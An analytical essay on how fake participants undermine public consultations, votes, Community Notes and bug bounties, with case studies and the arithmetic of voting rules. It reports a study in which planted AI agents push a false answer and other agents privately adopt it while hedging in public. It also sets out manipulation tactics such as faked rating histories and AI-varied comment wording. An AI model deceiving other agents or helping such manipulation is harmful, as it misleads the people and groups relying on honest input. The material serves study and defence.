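AI models can write a plausible condition for withdrawing almost any objection, but it is less clear whether they would keep to it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models' receptiveness in five-turn debates depended on the user's politics, which suggests that the same evidence might move a model more when it comes from one user than from another. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared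 models with human experts on disability assessments. The models rated their own intellectual humility much higher than the experts rated theirs (41.43 against 29.03), but their judgments were no more coherent. Professed humility was unrelated to consistency in both groups. A direct test would be to ask a model for its condition, supply evidence that meets it, and see whether the model withdraws the objection.

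## Invented objectors in consultations and votes

Even a perfect test of one objector's good faith would not show how many objectors there really are. The grant panel's formula gives 2 points for each account that backs an objection, and many public bodies take a view more seriously when more people seem to hold it. Rules that protect small groups are the easiest to exploit, because inventing a small group takes few accounts.

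Suppose 1,000 real people take part in a consultation, and the organisers must respond to any view held by at least a share t of the participants. If nobody real holds the view, an attacker needs s Sybils, where

s ≥ 1,000t / (1 − t).

If t is 10%, an attacker facing 1,000 real people needs 112 Sybils, compared with 1,001 to win a bare majority. If 50 of those people already hold the protected view, 56 Sybils are enough.

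A fixed number gives even less protection in a large crowd. Leicester's rule requires objections from six addresses, whether 50 people care about the building or 50,000. A percentage has a different weakness, because opponents can use Sybils to remove the objectors' protection. If 150 of the 1,000 people object, 501 invented supporters bring the objectors' share below 10%.

### Fake comments for and against

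The 2017 dispute over net neutrality drew fake comments on both sides. Net neutrality rules barred American internet providers from slowing or blocking particular websites, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, invited comments on repealing them. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that state investigators found nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband for America, a group funded by the industry, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced over 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, and over 1.6 million more on that side came from a source the investigators could not identify.

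The two sets of fakes were similar in size and together outnumbered the roughly 4 million genuine comments by more than four to one. The companies that ran the industry campaign copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data from a breach. Checking that each name belonged to a real person would therefore have missed many of the fakes. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies themselves knew of the fraud.

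In Ohio, the apparently fake comments opposed a project, a 94-megawatt solar farm that Open Road Renewables wanted to build in Morrow County. Doug Herling, a vice-president of the company, found at least 34 comments, all against the farm, from people who seemed to have given false names or lied about living in the county. A Canary Media reporter searched voter and phone records for the 34 people and found only one in the town stated (*Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?*, 2026). An email to that person bounced. Such records miss some real residents, but they probably would not miss 33 out of 34.

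Herling then removed the suspect, anonymous and duplicate comments. Among the remaining commenters, he found 78% support overall, 58% within the county and 44% in the three townships where the farm would stand. These are the developer's own figures, but they show that the result depends heavily on whose opinions are counted, even without fakes.

The state's Power Siting Board refused the permit in March 2026. According to Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but said there was substantial opposition without them. Its staff had supported the farm until one township trustee changed his mind. His township then opposed the farm by two votes to one, which made local governments' opposition unanimous. There is no evidence that the 34 comments decided the outcome. They may have had an indirect effect, since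 Herling testified that opponents had exaggerated public hostility to win over local officials, including by claiming that residents were ten to one against the farm. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, also mentions seemingly fake comments against renewable energy elsewhere in the country, and reports that Ohio's regulators have done little about them.

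In New Mexico, the reported fakes supported a project. Developers of Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, applied for an air quality permit. Residents of the state's three largest cities said that comments in favour had appeared under their names without permission, after canvassers for the project approached them. Several elected officials made similar complaints. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise*, describes the state attorney general's analysis of all 17,419 comments:

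- About 60% contained the same letter in favour. They came from some 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each.
- About 4,700 comments, mostly opposed, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- Another 22, in the names of officials, local governments and organisations, came from one computer. Several of the officials said they had not written or authorised them.

The attorney general wrote that his letter did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what they intended. Sincere people often sign form letters. The 17 addresses might include campaign offices or websites that passed on comments from real people. The complaints about stolen names concern comments supporting the project, but the opposing comments need checking too.

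### A comment count that anyone could raise

Until recently, people could inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the main American website for comments on proposed federal rules, without inventing any names. Anyone who uploaded a file could enter the number of people it represented, and the site added that number, up to 999,999, to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land management docket (the public file for a proposed rule), where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

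Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants as a sign of public interest. The true number was about 164,000, roughly a third of that figure but still a very large response to a real controversy.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. On 10 September it relabelled the count to explain that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, and in October the test docket still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted. Marcum and Haddad also found a maintenance order for a single aircraft model with 656,575 comments received and four posted. They cannot prove that anyone inflated that number, and some large gaps have innocent causes. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

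In principle, invented objectors should not affect a federal rule. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, directs attention to the substance of distinct arguments and does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. A million copies of one argument should therefore carry no more weight than a single copy.

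In practice, a large count attracts press coverage, and the comments take time to process. Published comments on the site averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle comments for the government, warn that a high total can make it harder to find the few comments with information an agency could use. Other authorities give public opinion a more direct role. In New Mexico, the attorney general asked for a ruling on whether the disputed comments should count towards "significant public interest" in the permit.

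### Planted participants in a discussion

False participants can also join a discussion to change other people's minds. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of ten AI agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. The researchers told none, one or three of the agents to argue for the same false answer. After every round, they privately asked each of the other agents for its own answer.

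With no planted agents (Sybils), 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One Sybil raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Limiting the number of Sybils would therefore have helped only a little, because one did about three-quarters as much damage as three.

Having more honest participants did not help much either. When the researchers paired one planted agent with one ordinary agent, 45.6% of the ordinary agents ended up wrong, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary agents that adopted the false answer helped to spread it. Those that still had the right answer openly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their messages.

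Anyone reading the discussion would have underestimated how often the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer. In groups with three planted agents, the ordinary agents did so after 51.6% of their messages but endorsed the answer in only 19.7%. The rest of the time they mostly hedged or talked about something else.

These results look very different from Qian's, in which forced objections hardly ever changed an agent's answer. Qian's agents discussed matters of opinion and received objections only at selected points, whereas Huang and colleagues' planted agents repeated a false fact over many rounds. The other agents in the newer study also had no warning that anyone might mislead them. All the agents were AI models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how people would respond to a planted participant.

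### Votes that extra identities cannot swing

An organiser could choose a voting rule that gives people no reason to create Sybils, instead of looking for them. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter can get a better result by casting additional votes. It also seems reasonable to want participation, which means that nobody does better by not voting, and neutrality, which means that the rule treats all the options alike.

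Together these properties rule out almost every useful way to vote. Suppose 100 people vote for A and one votes for B. If another vote for A made A more likely to win, an existing supporter of A would gain by casting it under a false name. If it made A less likely to win, a real supporter of A would do better not to vote. The extra vote must therefore leave A's chances unchanged, and so must every vote for A after the first. The result at 100 to 1 then has to be the same as at 1 to 1, which is a coin toss under a neutral rule.

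*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule with these properties, for any number of options. Each rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses between them. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, but if even one voter disagrees, a coin flip decides. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) weakens the requirement to cover only exact copies of a voter's own ballot. Even then, no rule without randomness can satisfy it along with participation and neutrality.

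Such rules protect dissent far too much. A lone dissenter has as much influence as the other 100 voters combined, so she gains nothing from a second account.

Groups that choose a set of items, such as which objections to investigate, have slightly better options. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó, which assumes that a voter's opinion of each item does not depend on which others are chosen. Only two false-name-proof rules also reward honest voting, treat all items alike and allow any set to win. One accepts every item that gets at least one vote, and the other accepts only items that everyone votes for.

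No threshold in between qualifies, including Leicester's threshold of six addresses. The American procedure for "direct final" rules does qualify, because one significant adverse comment stops the rule and further ones have no additional effect.

### Charging for extra identities

The argument about 100 votes to 1 assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each person cast one free vote and suppose that every further vote costs c, measured as a share of what winning is worth to that voter. If both options have at least one vote, the best false-name-proof rule lets the leading option win with probability

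1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, a lead of three votes wins 95% of the time and a lead of four always wins. In a large electorate, very close results are rare, so the rule nearly always chooses the option that most people prefer.

This protection fails when people act together. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and c is 0.15. If both supporters of A cast an extra vote, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. To prevent this, the rule must give each extra vote less influence as the number of people who could share its cost grows. With c at 0.1 and opinion split two to one, the resulting rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in a large electorate.

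The cost must also be large compared with what the attacker stands to win. If the outcome is worth $10 million to a company and a fake comment costs 49 cents, c is about 0.00000005. Under the rule for single attackers, an option leading by a million votes would then win only about 55% of the time.

Fees have the same limitation when participants share a prize. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) give the example of a prize of 10 split equally among all identities, with a fee of 0.1 per identity. Someone who faces three other participants earns 2.4 with one identity, 3.8 with two, and a maximum of about 6.8 with 14. The fee would have to be at least 1.5 to make a second identity unprofitable, which is 60% of an honest participant's 2.5 share of the prize.

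Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose reducing the total prize as more identities appear. A person with two identities collects two shares, so each new identity must at least halve everyone's share to remove the incentive to invent one. With four participants, the organiser could then pay out at most half the prize, and with ten, only about 2%.

### Favouring the status quo

A different approach accepts that some voters are Sybils and makes change harder to approve. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) argues that every vote should include the status quo as an option. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) uses that option as a defence by adding imaginary votes for the status quo to the votes cast. The rule aims to prevent Sybils from forcing a change that most real people oppose, or blocking one that every real voter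 wants.

Suppose everyone votes and a share σ of the voters are Sybils. In the worst case for a proposal's opponents, all the Sybils support it. More than half of the real voters must then support it too, which makes a total of

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2.

If Sybils make up a share σ of voters, a proposal needs more than (1 + σ)/2 of all votes, which is 60% when σ is 20%. Real voters make up the remaining 1 − σ, so they can pass a proposal by themselves only if 1 − σ > (1 + σ)/2, which means σ must be less than one third.

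No other rule can do better, because once Sybils make up more than a third of accounts, the same votes can have two opposite explanations. Suppose 31 of 91 accounts are Sybils and the vote is 60 to 31 for change. If the Sybils are the 31 opponents, all 60 real people want change. If they are all among the supporters, the real people oppose change by 31 to 29. The organiser sees the same count either way, so cannot give the right answer in both cases.

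The same protection works against genuine reformers. This table shows how much support a proposal must exceed:

| Sybils, as a share of voters | Share of all votes needed | Share of real voters needed if all Sybils support change | Share of real voters needed if all Sybils oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 50% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 50% | 93% |
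| One third | 67% | 50% | 100% |

A supermajority rule meant to guard against Sybils can block reform even when there are none. If the organiser requires 60% support, a proposal with 58% fails. Such a rule would have made it harder for fake supporters to push through Project Jupiter, but it would have made the apparent fakes in Ohio more effective because they defended the status quo.

A rule that protects small groups has to raise its threshold for the same reason. Suppose the organisers want to protect any view held by 10% of real people, and 20 of every 100 accounts are Sybils. All 20 might back the same view, so it needs 28 accounts behind it before the organisers can be sure that at least 8 of the 80 real people hold it. A view with no Sybils behind it would need 28 real people out of 80, or 35%. The rule would no longer protect most of the groups they designed it for.

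Low turnout makes matters worse. Let μ be the share of everyone, Sybils included, who are real people that do not vote. Meir and colleagues prove that both guarantees are possible only if

3σ + 2μ < 1.

Even without Sybils, no threshold works if half of the people don't take part, because the absent half might all oppose the change. Meir and colleagues mention a vote on part of the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. Most public consultations probably reach an even smaller share of the people they affect.

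### Proof of personhood

All these rules would work better with fewer Sybils. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a person who has no other account in the system. An organiser might scan people's irises, inspect official documents or hold meetings at the same time in different places, since nobody can attend two at once. Each method needs someone to vouch for identities, as Douceur's argument implies, and each excludes some real people.

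A good system would have prevented the misuse of names reported in New Mexico, because a canvasser would have needed a resident's credential, not just her name, to comment. It cannot stop anyone from paying real people to take part. At 49 cents each, the 112 false participants in the consultation of 1,000 would cost about $55. Hiring 112 people at $20 each would cost $2,240, about 40 times as much but still very little compared with the $98 million that Open Road Renewables planned to invest in its solar farm.

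### Detecting linked accounts

Officials can also look for accounts that share an internet address, a computer or identical wording, but these checks can affect the two sides unevenly. If New Mexico had accepted only one comment from each internet address, the 4,700 mostly opposed comments would have shrunk to 17, while the roughly 10,000 identical letters in favour would still have numbered about 9,000. Officials still would not have known which group contained more real people.

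Attackers can also adapt by using a different address for each account, asking an AI model to vary the wording, or having some accounts pose as members of opposing camps. Honest people who share a library computer or a campaign's website are less likely to take such precautions, so a strict filter may catch more of them than of the attackers. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment website in August 2026 (KSFR, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*, 2026), but most of the patterns the attorney general described would be hard to judge automatically on any website.

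Asking people directly is slower but gives better evidence. An agency could contact a random sample of the people named on the comments and ask whether they sent them. If everyone in a sample of 400 replied, the agency would know the share of false comments to within about five percentage points. Meir and colleagues suggest using a sample to estimate σ, so that an organiser could base a threshold on evidence. Missing replies make the estimate less certain, because some of the names are invented and others belong to real people who are busy.

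### Drawing participants at random

An organiser can avoid much of the problem by choosing the participants instead of letting them volunteer. If officials draw names from a reliable register, such as an electoral roll, creating 112 email accounts does not improve an attacker's chance of being selected. Drawing from an open list of accounts does not help, because the attacker's accounts would make up about a tenth of the sample, as they do of the list.

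Random selection also reduces the damage from low turnout. When the real people who vote are a random sample of all real people, those who stay away have much the same opinions as those who vote. Meir and colleagues show that the limit for a large population then becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means Sybils must make up less than a third of the votes cast, however few people vote. This only holds if the people drawn agree to take part, because if most refuse, the organiser again relies on volunteers.

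Random sampling's main disadvantage for dissenters is that it can miss a small group. If 10% of a large population holds a view, a random panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including nobody who holds it. On a panel of 100, the share holding it will fall below 10% about 45% of the time, so a strict 10% threshold would often fail to protect the view.

The people who know most about a problem may be too few for a random sample to reach. An organiser can use a random panel to learn how common a view is, and an open call for comments to collect arguments and facts. Neighbours who know that a building site floods will probably not be on the panel, but they can write in, and one letter with photographs can be enough to show the problem.

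## Fake diversity of viewpoint in Community Notes

An organiser who has no register of real people can instead look at who agrees with whom. X (formerly Twitter) does this in Community Notes, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. According to X, a note appears publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful". Ranking items by support from people who usually disagree is called bridging. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

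If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could attach notes to the smaller camp's posts whenever it liked. Under bridging, the larger camp also needs support from the smaller one, so the smaller camp's members have real power over which notes appear. That gives outsiders a reason to impersonate them and gives the smaller camp a reason to vote as a bloc.

### How the formula separates quality from viewpoint

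Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then looks for the numbers that best predict all these ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The overall mean is the same for every rating, and leniency is high for people who call most notes helpful. The program works out viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. People who like the same notes get viewpoint scores on the same side of zero, and so do the notes they like. The last term raises the predicted rating when a rater and a note are on the same side, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

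A note's quality is the support that leniency and viewpoint can't explain. X publishes a note only if its quality reaches 0.40, its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions described below.

To see why support from one camp is not enough, suppose the overall mean and each rater's leniency are both 0.17, which are typical values on X. A "helpful" rating of 1 then leaves 0.66 for the last two terms to explain. If everyone who has rated the note has a viewpoint of 0.5 and found it helpful, any quality q and note viewpoint v will fit perfectly as long as

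q + 0.5v = 0.66.

The program chooses among these combinations of quality (q) and viewpoint (v) by penalising large values. As Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint. Minimising 5q² + v² gives q = 0.29 and v = 0.73, so the program attributes more than half of the support to a shared viewpoint. The note fails on both quality and viewpoint, no matter how many people who share that viewpoint approve of it.

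The table applies X's penalties to two camps with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5, which stay fixed throughout.

| Ratings from the first camp | Ratings from the second camp | Note's quality | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 helpful | None | 0.27 | No |
| 400 helpful | None | 0.29 | No |
| 40 helpful | 5 helpful | 0.47 | Yes |
| 40 helpful, 5 not helpful | 5 helpful | 0.42 | Yes |
| 40 helpful | 5 helpful, 5 not helpful | 0.35 | No |

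Five supporters from the second camp help a note more than 360 additional supporters from the first. Five objections from the second camp also hurt it more than five from the first. A rating from the camp with fewer raters on a note has more effect, whether it supports or opposes the note, and so does a rating from an account that convincingly poses as a member of that camp.

The formula protects only minorities that differ along its single scale of viewpoint, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. A group that disagrees with everyone else for another reason, such as specialist knowledge, gets no special weight. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues warn in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that adding more scales could lead the program to bridge differences in writing style or humour.

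They also prove that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's quality. In the table's first row, 40 people with a viewpoint of 0.5 all rate the note "helpful", and its quality is 0.27. If someone from the same camp with a more extreme viewpoint of 1 then rates it "not helpful", its quality rises to 0.32, compared with 0.28 if that person rates it "helpful". If shared viewpoint explained the camp's support, its most extreme member should have liked the note most. Since that person did not, the program attributes more of the support to quality.

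### Faking agreement between camps

Community Notes estimates a rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, so someone who runs several false accounts can give them histories that seem to belong to opposing camps. When all the accounts support the same note, the formula counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

Selvam and colleagues simulated this with X's public data. They added 100 fake accounts and had each one rate 100 existing notes, which gave the accounts viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. They then calculated how many extra ratings real notes less than two weeks old would each need to reach the threshold.

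Up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median quality needed fewer than ten ratings, assuming false accounts could have viewpoints anywhere from −1 to 1. With the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7.0%. Most of the notes at risk were mediocre rather than terrible. In the bottom quarter by quality, the figure was at most 1.0%, and ten ratings were never enough for a note scoring below −0.05, the level at which X marks notes as not helpful.

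The researchers estimate the cost as

cost = ratings needed × (accounts needed per rating × $3 + $0.05),

where $3 pays for a month of phone service, because X requires each rater to verify a phone number, and $0.05 pays for about ten seconds of someone's time. At one account per rating, ten ratings cost $30.50. This is the price of beating the core formula alone, before X's other safeguards.

The estimate leaves out the cost of building each account's rating history. At five cents a rating, ten accounts casting 100 ratings each, as in the simulation, would add $50. An attacker pays this only once and can reuse the accounts unless X detects them.

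Four of the study's seven authors (Jay Baxter, Sophie Hilgard, Brad Miller and Keith Coleman) work on Community Notes for xAI, which runs it. Nikil Selvam, the lead author, previously interned on the same team. They know the system well but have an interest in how its defences appear. Outsiders can at least repeat the calculations, because X publishes the code and the ratings.

### Blocking notes

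Keeping a good note off the site takes fewer accounts than promoting a bad one, because many published notes only just qualify. Laprevotte rebuilt X's core formula and found that published notes had a median quality score of 0.416, just above the 0.40 cutoff. In his simulation, 24.4% of published notes could come down after one "not helpful" rating from an established account, and 66.4% after five. Five accounts could promote only 4.0% of the notes still waiting for a decision. X protects some published notes slightly by keeping them up until their score falls below 0.39 instead of 0.40.

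In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated a broader campaign against all the good notes from one side. They ran X's code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters, some of whom marked down every good note on the targeted side and otherwise rated honestly. When these manipulative raters made up about 20% of the total, X's code published none of the targeted notes, while notes on the other side were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

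X's code filters out raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This filter worked while bad raters were rare. But in a scenario where they marked down good notes from both sides, it failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because by then they were influencing the decisions that the filter compared their ratings with.

Because the data are invented, these percentages are only a rough guide to the real site. About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note, so 20% of them would be about 260,000 accounts. A real campaign could probably succeed with far fewer. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran X's code without some of these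 raters, different notes appeared, and the outcome often depended on a few dozen users.

There is evidence that small groups have tried to manipulate Community Notes ratings. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 election. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others linked to the Conservative Party. An unusually high share of these notes stopped being shown publicly. Indicator could not tell who ran the accounts, and says the group's arguments against corrections were sometimes right.

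A campaign can also be public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note, which corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, lost its public status about a day later. The timing suggests the appeal worked, although the note might have lost that status anyway because of other raters.

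Notes can fail to appear even when no one coordinates to block them. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes, and one of these posts drew 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none won enough agreement to appear. Sincere partisans who reject a note can leave much the same ratings as a group that has agreed to block it, so X can't easily take away one group's power to block notes without weakening the other's.

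### X's defences

X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate a note's quality without them to see whether it changes sharply. This is the most direct defence against faked agreement, because a group that reuses its accounts leaves a clearer pattern each time, but it is weaker against a group that attacks a single note and stops. X also recalculates quality without the most active 0.1% of raters, which again works best against frequently used accounts.

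Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero. This stops a campaign by one undisguised camp, but it does little against accounts with faked histories, whose purpose is to supply support from both sides.

Selvam and colleagues therefore added a check based on solicited ratings, which X requests from contributors instead of waiting for them to find a note. X calculates the note's quality once from all its ratings and once from the solicited ones. If the two results differ too much, X withholds the note. An attacker can send any number of accounts to a note but can't choose which contributors X asks.

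If X asked a random 1% of eligible accounts to rate each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten solicited ratings on average. At $3 per account, those ratings would cost about $3,000 instead of about $30. The attacker could spread this cost by using the same accounts against many notes, but that would give X more chances to notice the pattern. The hundredfold increase is a calculated estimate rather than the result of a test on the live system.

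The check only works for notes with enough solicited ratings to compare. Laprevotte looked at two groups of about 11,500 notes that different publication rules would add. Only 5.5% of notes in one group and 28.8% in the other had at least three solicited ratings.

The check also cannot help a good note that a group has marked down, and neither can the minimum from each side, because both can only withhold notes. Of the defences described here, only discarding the ratings of linked accounts could restore a blocked note.

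Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving some raters more influence than others. X's formula adjusts for raters' viewpoints, then counts every rater equally when estimating a note's quality. Their version gives more weight to raters whose past ratings, adjusted in the same way, match the quality estimated from everyone's ratings. It matched the accuracy of X's formula on high-traffic notes with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, and simulated attacks changed its scores much less.

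This is a form of peer prediction, which scores answers by comparing them with other people's when nobody can check the truth. Under it, a careful rater who often sees faults that others miss would lose influence. A patient attacker could also build up influence by rating ordinary notes sensibly, then use it later.

### Publishing by precedent

Most defences delay notes, which are already slow to appear. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. The defences also leave many false posts without a note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 93.1% of false posts about the American midterm elections carried no note.

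Part of the delay comes from the penalty on quality, which Laprevotte compares to starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If a note has k ratings and they point to a quality of r on average, the formula gives it

quality = r × k / (k + 9).

A note with r = 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, although its ratings were good enough from the start. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that met the core formula's other main conditions and had good enough ratings, but too few of them to reach 0.40. Many never will, because ratings often stop arriving within a day or so.

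He proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence that was enough for each of five earlier notes. The new note must equal or beat each of them on eight measures, four for each side: weight of support, weight of opposition, number of raters and number of strongly partisan raters. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may have evidence at least as strong. The note must still qualify after one hypothetical objection of the greatest possible weight is added.

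Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 that X did not. It would have published the shared notes a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The extra notes were rated about as helpful as those that only X published. Among solicited ratings that were either "helpful" or "not helpful", 85.8% were "helpful" for the extra notes, 86.5% for the notes that only X published, and 92.0% for the shared notes.

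He suggests running the rule alongside X's own, so that a note appears if either approves it. Attackers then have to defeat both rules to block a note but only one to promote it. Laprevotte also tested a stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing one or two supporting ratings:

| System | Notes added | Typical timing compared with X | Notes one account can block | Notes five accounts can promote |
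|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's core formula alone | – | – | 24.4% | 4.0% |
| With precedents | 35,945 | 53 minutes earlier | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| With precedents, minus one supporter | 19,927 | 10 minutes earlier | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| With precedents, minus two supporters | 10,141 | 22 minutes later | 13.3% | 7.0% |

Each step that makes agreement harder to fake also reduces the number of notes added, delays their publication and makes notes easier to block. These results come from simulations that used established accounts and left out X's detection of linked raters. Laprevotte also kept the list of precedents fixed. If X kept adding to it, an attacker who got five weak notes published could use them as precedents for other notes.

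### Open data

X releases its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Attackers can use this data to estimate how the formula will score a note and where it will place their accounts. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of building such a prediction tool at less than $20, and see no way to raise it much without giving up openness.

Keeping X's data secret would slow attackers down, but Laprevotte used that data to measure the downsides of publishing notes faster, and Nudo and colleagues used it to find out how few people can decide whether a note is shown. In their 2025 study, Truong and colleagues could test only X's algorithm because neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to its data or algorithm.

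## Paying bounties for objections

Most dissent metrics reward an objection before anyone knows whether it is right, but a bounty pays only after someone has confirmed it, so being in a minority earns nothing by itself. Software projects pay bug bounties for reports of security flaws, and some governments pay whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case. Bounties still attract large numbers of worthless reports, because a report can take a minute to send and a day to check.

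### The arithmetic of a flood

Suppose the grant panel drops its formula D and pays a prize V of $500 for each objection that identifies a real flaw in a proposal. If a report costs its sender s and has a chance p of success, the sender gains on average

pV − s.

Sending a report is worthwhile whenever p, its chance of earning the bounty, is above s/V, the cost of producing it divided by the bounty. For a $500 bounty, that cutoff was 12% when a plausible report took $60 worth of someone's time. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $2, the cutoff falls to 0.4%.

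Someone who sends 100 AI-written reports, each with a 2% chance of winning, spends $200 and expects $1,000 in prizes. If the panel spends five hours on each report, at $60 an hour, it pays $30,000 for checking and can expect to find two flaws.

A smaller prize would deter careful reviewers before it deterred the careless sender. A careful reviewer who spends $100 worth of time on a report with a 60% chance of success needs a prize of more than $167 to profit on average, but the prize would have to be below $100 to deter the careless sender.

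A deposit can separate the two. The sender pays d with each report and gets it back only if the report succeeds, so the average gain becomes pV − (1 − p)d − s. Sending is then worthwhile only if

p > (s + d) / (V + d).

With a $14 deposit, the careless sender goes from gaining $8 per report to losing about $6. The careful reviewer's average gain falls only from $200 to $194.

The deposit can be far smaller than the $300 cost of checking. If finding a flaw is worth $10,000 to the panel, a report is worth checking when its chance of success is above 300/9,500, or 3.2%. A $14 deposit puts the sender's cutoff at almost the same level, 3.1%. A $100 deposit would raise it to 17% and discourage many reports the panel would want to read.

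This assumes that senders can judge their own chances, and an overconfident sender will keep paying and losing. The panel also has a reason to cheat, because it saves the $500 prize and keeps the $14 when it rejects a valid report. Senders would need someone independent to appeal to.

### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how volunteers and staff handled its bounty in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). By September 2025 the scheme had collected almost 600 reports in just over six years, and three or four more were arriving each week. A team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Each report took anything from hours to several days and usually occupied several of the seven.

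In 2024 the team confirmed about 15% of reports as real vulnerabilities, so it checked about seven for each one it found. By the project's own count, the share fell below 5% in 2025, or more than 20 checks for each real flaw. AI had made up many of the new reports. One example in the slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) names a function that does not exist and includes a made-up record of a crash. The slides also describe such reports as confident and "overly polite", so a courteous tone did not help the team identify real ones.

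The Linux news site LWN lists the measures Stenberg tried. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The curl project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now says the project never offers rewards.

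By April the false reports had almost disappeared, but Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the total number of reports at about double the 2025 rate. The confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%. Ending the bounty probably removed some careless senders, but it can't be the whole explanation. AI tools improved over the same months, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. People also kept reporting without a prize, because finding a flaw in well-known software brings public credit, which is part of V in the formula.

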